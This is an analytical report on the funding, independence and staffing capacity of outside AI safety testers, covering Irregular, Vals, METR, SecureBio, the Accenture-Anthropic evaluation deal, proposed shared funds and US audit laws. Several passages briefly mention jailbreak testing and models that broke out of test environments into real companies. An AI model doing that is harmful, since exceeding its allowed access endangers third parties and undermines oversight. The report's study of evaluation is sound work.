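Venture capital supports much of the private hacking work. Irregular (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its annual revenue was then in the "millions", so the round equalled years of sales. Irregular also helps developers build defences against the attacks it simulates. A firm that sells both tests and defences has a reason to exaggerate problems as well as a reason to please its clients.

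Vals AI, a startup that tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Vals's revenue had grown eightfold since 2025. Most of Vals's tests cover law, finance and software, but some cover hacking and biosecurity. Developers pay Vals to test their models, and companies use the results to choose between models. Vals has also started a testing programme for US federal agencies.

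Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, compares AI companies paying for tests of their models to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the US university entrance exam. But the College Board has so many customers that it can disappoint any one of them with little risk, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each one matters to a firm that tests them. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have backed testers as well as OpenAI, so they may gain when a model those testers evaluate sells well.

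Nonprofits rely mainly on grants. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for all of 2024 in its latest filing with the US tax authority. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR is clearly much better funded than it was.

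Most grants are far smaller. Until April 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited proposals for better tests of dangerous abilities. It expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million and set a higher bar for companies than for nonprofits. An earlier round of its grants paid for benchmarks such as Cybench, which government institutes then used to test models before release.

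SecureBio has a more mixed income than METR, from licences, government contracts and fees that cover the cost of some assessments.

Consultancies earn so much elsewhere that testing barely affects their income. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that Accenture bought Faculty, a British AI company, in March 2026. Faculty tests models for several developers and also builds AI systems for governments, armed forces and health services. Deloitte, which graded weapons plans for Anthropic, sells audits and business advice. Accenture and Deloitte both advise companies on adopting AI, so they may recommend a developer's products while assessing their dangers.

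Governments buy testing as well. SecureBio's government clients include CAISI and the European AI Office, which in 2025 put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender. That year CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, as its first outside evaluator. Under the terms in the company's announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale could test a developer's model and the developer could then decide whether to share the results with the government. A few months later Meta bought 49% of Scale, which shows that a tester can lose its independence after a government has approved it.

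The developers also jointly pay for some research on testing through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023 with more than $10 million from its members and philanthropists. The fund gives research grants but does not commission checks of particular models before release.

### Why critics distrust paid testers

The critics cite two failures in finance, one of them in credit ratings. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that if one agency refused a bank a top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies ended up giving top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages.

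The other failure involved side business. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. It adds that research on financial auditing shows such incentives bias findings in favour of the client's management.

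Applied to AI, the argument is that the developer selects the tester, so a tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to report mild findings. On this view, nothing else in the arrangement is strong enough to offset that reason, so the tester's reports can't be trusted, however honest its staff are. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that testers who depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

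The argument is sound if all three premises hold, and each of them is partly true.

Developers choose their testers, but there are too few qualified firms for them to shop around as banks did for credit ratings. An unhappy developer can more easily commission less testing, since most testing is voluntary. Banks also needed a top rating to sell their securities, whereas no rule requires a developer to get a passing grade from SecureBio before releasing a model.

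Unlike a bank that received a low rating, a developer can also make some use of unfavourable findings. SecureBio's report of weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra let OpenAI fix them before launch. But the developer's interest in candour is strongest while the findings are private, and the same findings can embarrass it if they are published. Payment is therefore more likely to distort the published account than the test itself.

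A tester's incentive to keep a client happy depends on how much it would lose if the client left. SecureBio asks only for its costs, so it makes no profit on an assessment, but that doesn't remove its dependence on the client. Suppose a nonprofit recovers $500,000 in wages from one developer each year. If the developer leaves, the nonprofit must find that money elsewhere or lay people off. Irregular is better protected in one respect, because $80 million from investors would let it survive the loss of a client. But its investors expect growth, and it has few potential clients among frontier developers.

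There is little evidence that developers punish testers for harsh findings. Kalkar and colleagues argue from other industries, as do Koivula and Tlaie, and neither paper cites a developer that dropped a tester over a critical report. But confidentiality terms could hide such a case, and a tester that softened its findings in advance would never be dropped for them. According to its co-founder, Irregular kept all its clients in 2026 after its own mistakes helped models break into real companies. This suggests that developers don't drop testers lightly, but the mistakes embarrassed Irregular at least as much as its clients, so the episode doesn't show how developers would treat a tester whose findings embarrassed only them.

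### What could offset the pressure

The most direct remedy for client influence is for testers to publish their own reports. When SecureBio and Irregular did so for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could see what OpenAI had left out of its system card. Scores are also hard to skew, because both firms give similar tests to several developers' models and would have to mark one client's answers differently from everyone else's. Developers that license a test can also rerun it and notice an odd result. A tester could more easily favour a client by softening the wording of a report or choosing which findings to put first.

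Publication supports a tester's independence only if the tester controls what is published. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, protects that control, but a developer's contract can override the standard. Anthropic's approval rights over SecureBio's review of its risk report threaten the review's independence more than any fee would.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard. A tester that misses a danger loses credibility only if somebody finds out. Suppose a harsh report would cost a firm a client worth $2 million in future work, while being caught softening it would cost $10 million. If the client would certainly leave, softening the report pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. If the client would leave only one time in four, the expected loss from a harsh report falls to $500,000, and softening pays only when the chance of being caught is below 5%. A missed biological danger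 may never be discovered if nobody exploits it. Arthur Andersen had a reputation worth protecting, and it collapsed only after Enron's shareholders and employees had been harmed.

Refusing payment doesn't make a tester fully independent, because it still needs the developer to give it access. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC, but concern about future invitations still influenced the report. Losing access to a developer may also make METR less attractive to donors, who give partly because it can see things that others can't.

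Access also depends on employees being willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe him, evaluators will learn less from them, no matter who pays the evaluators.

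Donor funding brings its own bias. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Grants don't change that, and may reinforce it if donors choose people who think as they do.

The claim that a paid tester can't be independent is therefore too strong. Payment is one of several forms of dependence, and for outside firms like SecureBio it may matter less than access and control over publication. The claim is much more plausible when the tester has other business with the developer, because a harsh report could then cost it far more than the testing fee. Anthropic's most expensive evaluation partnership is with such a tester.

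### Accenture and Anthropic

The two companies announced their embedded-evaluation deal on 18 September 2026. Faculty's team would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

It isn't clear what the money is for. Anthropic describes it as building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's press release describes the same sum as investment "in AI safety", which could include work that a developer would have paid for anyway. Anthropic's share presumably includes Accenture's fees, but the announcements don't give a breakdown. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so by the usual test Accenture wouldn't be financially dependent on Anthropic.

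The main difficulty is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and Accenture would become a leading partner for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The announcement called Anthropic one of Accenture's select strategic partners. Accenture's consultants now make money by helping clients adopt the model its evaluators are supposed to criticise. A damning report would hurt Accenture's sales and alarm clients who had bought Claude on its advice.

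Investors seem to have valued the connection. ABC Money reports that Accenture's shares rose 6.65% in the 24 hours around the announcement. Accenture's quarterly earnings imply about 616 million shares, so the rise added roughly $7.5 billion to its market value, several times what the company had pledged to spend. Other news may have contributed, but a gain linked to closer ties with Anthropic gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with it.

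Some things count in Accenture's favour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, so it can sell a rival's model if it falls out with Anthropic. Its clients would blame it if Claude caused them serious harm, which gives it a reason to find problems early. But it has much less reason to tell the public about them, because it could protect its clients by warning Anthropic privately.

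The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but wants long-term funding to come from governments or a shared pool. Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic announced the payment and its own objection to such payments together. This openness is welcome, but it doesn't change the incentives.

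On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedded evaluation needs to be credible. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of SecureBio, METR and FAR.AI, all in a personal capacity. The table compares the Accenture contract with the letter's main conditions.

| Condition in the letter | What the companies have disclosed | Met? |
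|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | Accenture is a listed company with about 9,000 clients | Yes |
| The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with the developer | A joint business group and about 30,000 staff to be trained on Claude | No |
| No payment depends on the findings | Anthropic pays Accenture directly, on undisclosed terms | Unclear |
| The developer uses several evaluators with different expertise | The deal is non-exclusive, and METR and SecureBio joined in October | Yes |
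| The evaluator has full editorial control, subject only to limited, temporary redactions | Anthropic says it reserves approval over reports from new firms | Unclear for Faculty |
| The evaluator can expect to remain funded after unflattering findings | Five years of expected investment, with no published guarantee | Unclear |
| The evaluator has the access of a highly privileged employee | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Promised |

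The contract fails the condition on other business, unless "significant" means large relative to Accenture's revenue. Under that reading, any big enough company would pass, however much it sold alongside the developer. Arthur Andersen would also have passed, because Enron was only one of its many clients.

Under the letter's terms, developers may pay evaluators, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the funding should continue even after a bad report. Anthropic could therefore have met the financial conditions by hiring a firm with no other stake in Claude and guaranteeing its fee for several years.

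Few such firms exist, and the condition would be awkward for some signatories' employers. SecureBio licenses tests to the companies it assesses. Krishnan signed the letter, and Krishnan's firm, Vals, gets its income from developers. Licensing and testing may be too close to embedded evaluation to count as "other" business, but the letter doesn't define the term. Irregular sells defences to developers, which looks more like the business the letter is meant to exclude, but the letter doesn't cover Irregular's usual work, which is done outside developers' offices.

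Accenture could reduce the conflict without giving up the contract by separating Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude, basing no bonuses on sales to Anthropic, and publishing the fee. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic apart from the rest of its staff. Even with these changes, Accenture's chief executive would have an interest in both businesses and could set the evaluators' budget.

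### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, that spending was $19 billion to $100 billion a company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Five such companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of $200 million a year under the Accenture deal, so the industry could easily afford the fund.

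The formula bases the charge on capital spending, so a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could train a dangerous model and pay almost nothing. A charge based on the computing used to train a model would be fairer.

The bigger weakness is that companies could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't fire a member who annoys it. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. A testing fund with five voluntary donors would have the same problem whenever one of them objected to a report.

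Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay for third-party testing. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises auditors and collects compulsory fees from listed companies. In their scheme, one body would decide which testers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Testers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. A company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't choose its own tester.

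The payment rules are meant to remove any incentive to distort results. The administrator would pay testers at agreed milestones, such as delivery of the evidence and the final report. Testers would earn nothing extra for favourable results or for discovering more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, and neither the companies nor the original tester could veto that work. Testers could not sell companies advice on fixing the problems they found, so Irregular would have to choose between its two lines of business.

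The main drawbacks would be delay and the need for new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers release a model about every two months. A round of bidding for each model could take longer than the three weeks that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. The administrator could avoid the delay by assigning a tester to a developer for a year or two and then rotating, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest. But most of the bodies in the scheme don't exist yet, and the people qualified to staff them are mostly the current testers.

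A compulsory fund would also leave testers with a single customer. A firm that falls out with OpenAI today can still work for Google, but a firm that fell out with the fund's administrator would have no other source of work. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns work, and outside audits of the fund. Two of them, Chowdhury and Kalkar, work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from a compulsory market. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but they worry about the same kind of interest in others.

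### Government money and assigned testers

Governments could pay for the tests. Developers would then have no control over testers' income, and a government can also demand access in a way that a nonprofit can't. The main objection is that taxpayers would pay to check very rich companies' products. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that public bodies face salary caps, budget cuts and changes of political direction. Salary caps are a serious problem because the best testers could work for a developer instead. A government that wants its national companies to win may also not welcome a harsh report.

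A cheaper reform would keep the developer paying but let someone else choose the tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The authority can appoint the expert itself or let the firm do so, and the firm pays either way. An AI regulator could do the same without setting up a fund or raising a tax.

With so few specialists, the regulator would often pick the tester the developer would have picked. But the tester could report more freely if it knew the regulator would decide on its next job, because the developer could no longer threaten to hire someone else. The regulator would need legal power to make developers open their models to a firm they hadn't chosen, and developers would resist if that firm also worked for a rival. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a neutral arbitrator with binding powers to settle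 disputes over access. Without one, a developer could accept the assigned tester and then give it only a week with a heavily guarded model.

American lawmakers have begun to regulate testers without settling who should pay them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but doesn't require any developer to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. CNBC reports that Fathom helped draft the bill and that OpenAI supports its provision on verifiers.

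Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that from 2028 will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by people who are "financially independent" of them. If regulators read the phrase strictly, a developer could not pay its own auditor, and Illinois would need some form of shared fund within two years. If they follow the practice in financial auditing, where auditors count as independent even though their clients pay them, a contract like Accenture's might qualify as long as the evaluator had no other large business with the developer.

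## How much testing the field can do

However Illinois settles the question of payment, its audits will need people who can judge a frontier developer's work, and few people can. The field's capacity is the number of competent assessments it can finish in a year. A competent assessment needs qualified people, the right version of the model, enough time to follow up surprising results, and an honest account of what the testers couldn't check. Staff and money help, but adding more of either doesn't always lead to more assessments.

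Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays an interview in which METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the nonprofit had raised substantial funding but was struggling to find enough talented researchers to hire. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

Testers' staff also do a lot besides testing. In 2025 SecureBio's AI team compiled lists of dangerous biological topics that developers used to filter training data, according to Mueller and Donoughe. It also worked on defences against jailbreaks, briefed officials on export controls and helped another SecureBio project sort suspicious genetic sequences. This work may prevent more harm than another test would, but it doesn't increase the number of models tested.

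A testing firm can do only as many assessments as its scarcest resource allows. Suppose a firm has enough hackers for 20 assessments a year and enough secure test environments for 12, but developers give it early access to only eight models. It can finish eight assessments before release, and hiring more hackers won't raise that number.

### What runs out first

In biology, the scarcest inputs are experts and laboratory time. SecureBio needed 57 virologists to write its main knowledge test and 36 to set the human baseline. Testers also need experts to grade written answers and question models in open conversation, which leaves those experts less time to write new questions. Testers must also vet anyone who will see hazardous material.

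Laboratory trials are slower still. Active Site's trial with novices took about three months of laboratory work, while OpenAI went through four generations of its main model in about seven months of 2026. So a trial that starts with the newest model will probably finish after that model's successor has come out. Such a trial can show whether AI in general helps novices, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

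Biology testers also need more kinds of evidence than hacking testers, who can sometimes settle a question with one successful attack. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous ability in biology will probably emerge along a spectrum, without a clear line. A biology team therefore has to combine test scores, expert opinion and studies of people.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index saves some of this effort by combining several test scores into one number. Once the tests exist, updating the index for a new model takes little expert time. But Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well benchmark scores predict real-world risk, so a higher index can't replace the slower studies.

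Testers who evaluate hacking run short of safe environments and fresh targets. Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber, and Astra solved more than a third of its September challenges. Since the break-ins of 2026, each environment also takes more work, because Anthropic asks testers to check it before every evaluation and to monitor every run live. Irregular runs too many simulations for its staff to watch them all, so it would have to automate the monitoring.

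Jailbreak testing is easier to expand, because software can generate and launch attacks. Testers are often limited by their access to the finished safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and more attackers wouldn't have helped. Chemistry testers publish so little that outsiders can't tell what limits them, though Anthropic's reliance on two chemical weapons experts for Mythos Preview suggests a shortage of people.

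Late access to models limits testing in every domain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. A larger team can't fully make up for a late start, because testers have to fix their set-up and look at the first results before they can design follow-up tests. Apollo wants evaluators to see models much earlier in development. That would let them catch problems that arise during training, but they would have to assess each model several times instead of once.

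More staff would not remove the developer's control over access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish a capacity gap from a "control gap", in which evaluators help with a test but have no authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuity. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show it running any models. In the cases studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its computing, funding or model access were at most partially independent.

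None of these cases involved a specialist firm, and SecureBio and Irregular are much better resourced than most of the African projects. But they too depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to repeat a test as a condition of independence. Even a well-staffed tester can't repeat its test on a snapshot if it loses access when the engagement ends.

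### A small field with shared customers

Published staff numbers are patchy. The table combines figures from The Indian Express, Business Standard, Mueller and Donoughe, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It includes METR, which mostly does other kinds of testing, because METR competes to hire some of the same people.

| Organisation | Staff | Developers it has worked with or assessed |
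|---|---|---|
| Irregular | About 45 in August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Vals AI | About 30 in October 2026, up from eight earlier in the year | Not named in CNBC's report |
| SecureBio's AI team | Tripled in 2025, total not given | OpenAI and Anthropic; Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also cite its tests |
| METR | Under 50 full-time in October 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |

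Kevin Werbach, who directs a research centre on AI accountability at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". But some testers are growing quickly. Vals nearly quadrupled within a year, and SecureBio's team grew almost as fast. Most of their staff are therefore new, so for a while experienced people have to spend part of their time training them.

A few firms serve nearly all the large developers. This makes results comparable, but it also lets one firm's mistake affect much of the industry at once. Irregular's faulty set-up affected several developers, and Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests for several weeks. If SecureBio had to stop work for a similar reason, developers would struggle to replace it, because few other nonprofits or companies run a comparable range of biology tests.

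Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same community. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. The companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former developer staff make good evaluators.

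Rules about conflicts of interest have to trade independence against expertise. A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing any company in which they or their immediate family hold equity. That rule is easier to enforce and would exclude fewer people, but it wouldn't address friendships or shared beliefs.

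### What a year of releases would take

Kalkar and colleagues, citing a public timeline of model releases, estimate that a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months, which roughly fits that estimate. At one model every two months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would together release about 30 models a year. Some of these would be minor updates, so a low estimate might assume that only half need full testing.

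The table turns those releases into work for specialist testers. It is a rough calculation from stated assumptions, not a published estimate.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Models needing full tests each year | 15 | 30 |
| Domains per model | 3 (biology, hacking, jailbreaks) | 4 (adding chemistry) |
| Testers per domain | 3 | 6 |
| Weeks per test | 2 | 4 |
| **Total person-weeks** | **270** | **2,880** |
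| Full-time testers, at 44 working weeks a year | About 6 | About 65 |

Two weeks of testing falls between the six weekdays SecureBio had with GPT-5.5 and the 15 it had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and four weeks matches the EU Code's 20 business days. A team of three matches the number of SecureBio scientists who questioned GPT-5.5, and a team of six matches the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

Even the high figure implies only about 16 full-time testers in each domain, and Irregular alone has about 45 employees. The staff numbers therefore don't support the claim that the field is too small to test every frontier model once, though the calculation leaves out a good deal of work.

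The largest omission is the work of building the tests. FrontierCyber took six months to build. If ten people worked on it, which is a guess, that is about 260 person-weeks. Running hacking tests takes 90 person-weeks a year in the low case and 720 in the high case. Building one new test of FrontierCyber's size in each of four domains every year would add more than 1,000 person-weeks a year, and models now outgrow tests so quickly that yearly replacement is plausible.

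Launches also overlap. In the high case, an average of 2.3 models would be under test at any time. If launch dates were random, five or more would overlap about 8% of the time, or roughly four weeks a year. A single domain would then need 30 testers at once, nearly twice its average. Launches may bunch more than that because rivals watch one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new top models in November 2026. A firm that hires for the average will turn away or rush work at the busiest times, while one that hires for the peak will have idle staff for much of the year.

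Retesting would add to the workload. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, so a significant update would require a new review. SecureBio has found that refusal scores can differ by 20 points or more between runs on the same model. Having a second tester confirm each result would double the figures in the table.

Assessments of AI agents also need more runs than assessments of chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told Huo that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system adds sources of variation to the result, and moving on to several interacting agents adds more. Halving the margin of error on a success rate takes four times as many runs. Computers can do the runs, but people still have to investigate unusual results.

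Kalkar and colleagues would extend independent checks beyond frontier developers to companies that use AI for tasks such as screening job applicants. They would limit the checks to high-risk uses and don't expect virologists to review recruitment software. But a hospital or bank that wanted its AI system tested for security flaws would compete with OpenAI for the same hackers.

### What laws and pledges require

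An audit requires less new testing than a capability test does, because an auditor can rely partly on other people's tests. So far, American law has created more demand for auditors than for capability testers.

The American entries in the table follow Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation, except for the White House accord.

| Measure | Status | Audits | New capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
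| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yearly for large frontier developers, from 2028 | Not separately required |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Official status for independent verifiers; developers need not use them | None required |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Auditors must register with the state by 2029 | None required |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved verifiers | Voluntary |
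| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Every six months for the largest developers | Depends on later standards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Every six months, by verifiers licensed through CAISI | Depends on later standards |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the EU's AI Act | None in this sense | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | An outside "auditor or evaluator" | Either would satisfy the pledge |

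Illinois is the only American jurisdiction in the table that requires developers to give outsiders access. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent, and they audit the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the work involved. Six people will spend four months on one question, or about 100 person-weeks. At that rate, auditing five developers would take 500 person-weeks a year if the audits were yearly and 1,000 if they were every six months. Both figures are probably too low, because the Illinois audit covers more ground than Apollo's study. A field that grows as fast as Vals and SecureBio have could still supply that much work.

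The EU Code comes closest to requiring the kind of work these specialists do. Its signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for severe risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that can't find an evaluator has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

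The exception is realistic, because a rule cannot create more virologists, but it means that the shortage of testers weakens the rule. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer a short testing window or strict publication terms, receive no suitable applications and proceed without an outside test. Regulators would have to decide whether that counted as a genuine search.

The White House accord commits companies to less. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and Huo quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. CNBC notes that the plans did not settle who would fund the outside evaluators, what access they would get or how they would report. One evaluator with a narrow brief could satisfy the pledge, so it may bring testers a few more customers but not much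 more testing.

### Would mandates outrun the testers?

Many in the field worry that assessment would become compulsory before there are enough people to do it well. Developers would need a certificate by a fixed date, so any firm that could supply one would find customers, and competition would favour the quickest and cheapest firms. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Kalkar and colleagues fear that a profitable industry would reduce evaluation to checklists without scientific rigour.

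On these figures, the total number of staff probably isn't the main obstacle, at least for the few developers covered by existing laws. Eligibility could be a bigger one. Many of the most competent specialists earn money from developers through testing fees, licences or the sale of defences, and firms with no such income tend to have less experience of frontier models. If Illinois reads "financially independent" strictly, only a small fraction of the field could be both independent and competent.

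A shallow audit can also do more harm than no audit. If a developer allows a tester only a week, readers can discount the weak report that results, but a mandate might turn the same work into an official certificate. Under Connecticut's pilot, a company can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a careless check could help defeat the claim of someone the system had harmed.

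Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that more auditors wouldn't solve. She values outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her argument applies less to the specialists' domains, where a tester can establish, for example, that a model broke into a current phone, than to biology, where testers still disagree about which scores should cause alarm.

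The usual answer to the staffing problem is that large firms will enter the field. Accenture already has, through Faculty, and Curi names the defence contractor Booz Allen among the many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Such firms have project managers, secure offices and staff used to examining records, so they could take on much of the audit work. But they don't have a separate supply of virologists, and may hire them away from SecureBio. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large firms work in teams with specialist organisations, but warn that shared responsibility can leave nobody accountable for a mistake.

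Brundage and colleagues see universities as another source of evaluators. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have many of the necessary skills, and some would welcome the income. With short courses and graded credentials, they could join assessments in limited roles before leading them. This seems the most promising way to find more biologists who don't already depend on a developer. It would take several years, and no institutions yet exist to certify evaluators.

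Liability may keep capable firms out of the field. An auditor's fee is small compared with the damages that could follow a missed danger, or the cost of a lawsuit that a developer might bring over a harsh report, so Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to decline the riskiest models. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would attract more firms but also protect careless ones. Brundage and colleagues prefer protection that depends on following good practice and never leaves both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm.

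Automation increases the amount of testing more than its depth. FAR.AI's software could launch 1,000 attacks on each of four models, which no team could have done by hand at a reasonable cost. But Irregular still needs human experts to judge partial successes on FrontierCyber, and the AI agents that METR and Redwood used to read OpenAI's transcripts were often unreliable. Automated testing is most useful for repeating an established test on each new version of a model, which would free experts to work on new tests.

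Shared benchmarks save labour in a similar way. SecureBio argues for standard biology tests with fixed settings, so that scores are comparable across models. A developer can run a licensed benchmark itself in a few days, and an outside firm need only check the result. But developers start to target a standard test, and models outgrow it. Standardising a flawed test would also spread its faults. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations don't measure how much a model's answers vary or how often the code it writes contains security flaws.

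Longer notice would help soonest, because it depends only on the developer. If developers announced their testing dates two or three months ahead, firms could book outside experts, prepare environments and avoid some of the overlaps. Longer tests, by contrast, would reduce the number of models a team can cover, because a team of three can complete 22 two-week tests in a 44-week year but only 11 four-week tests. Developers may resist giving more notice, since launch dates slip and are commercially sensitive, but a confidential booking with a tester would reveal little.

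Legislators can also phase in the requirements. Kalkar and colleagues would start with the questions that evaluators can already answer reliably and add others as methods improve. They would license each firm only for the kinds of work it has shown it can do, so a firm that audits records well wouldn't automatically qualify to test a model in virology. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would stop a developer from passing by withholding information. This would only work if the report had consequences, such as a delayed launch or a second assessment at the developer's expense.

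Even a well-staffed audit has to leave things out. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag about the six METR researchers at Anthropic. He compared them with the teams of resident examiners that regulators station at large banks, and predicted that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of evaluators to rise as models become more capable, which at OpenAI and Anthropic would mean every few months.
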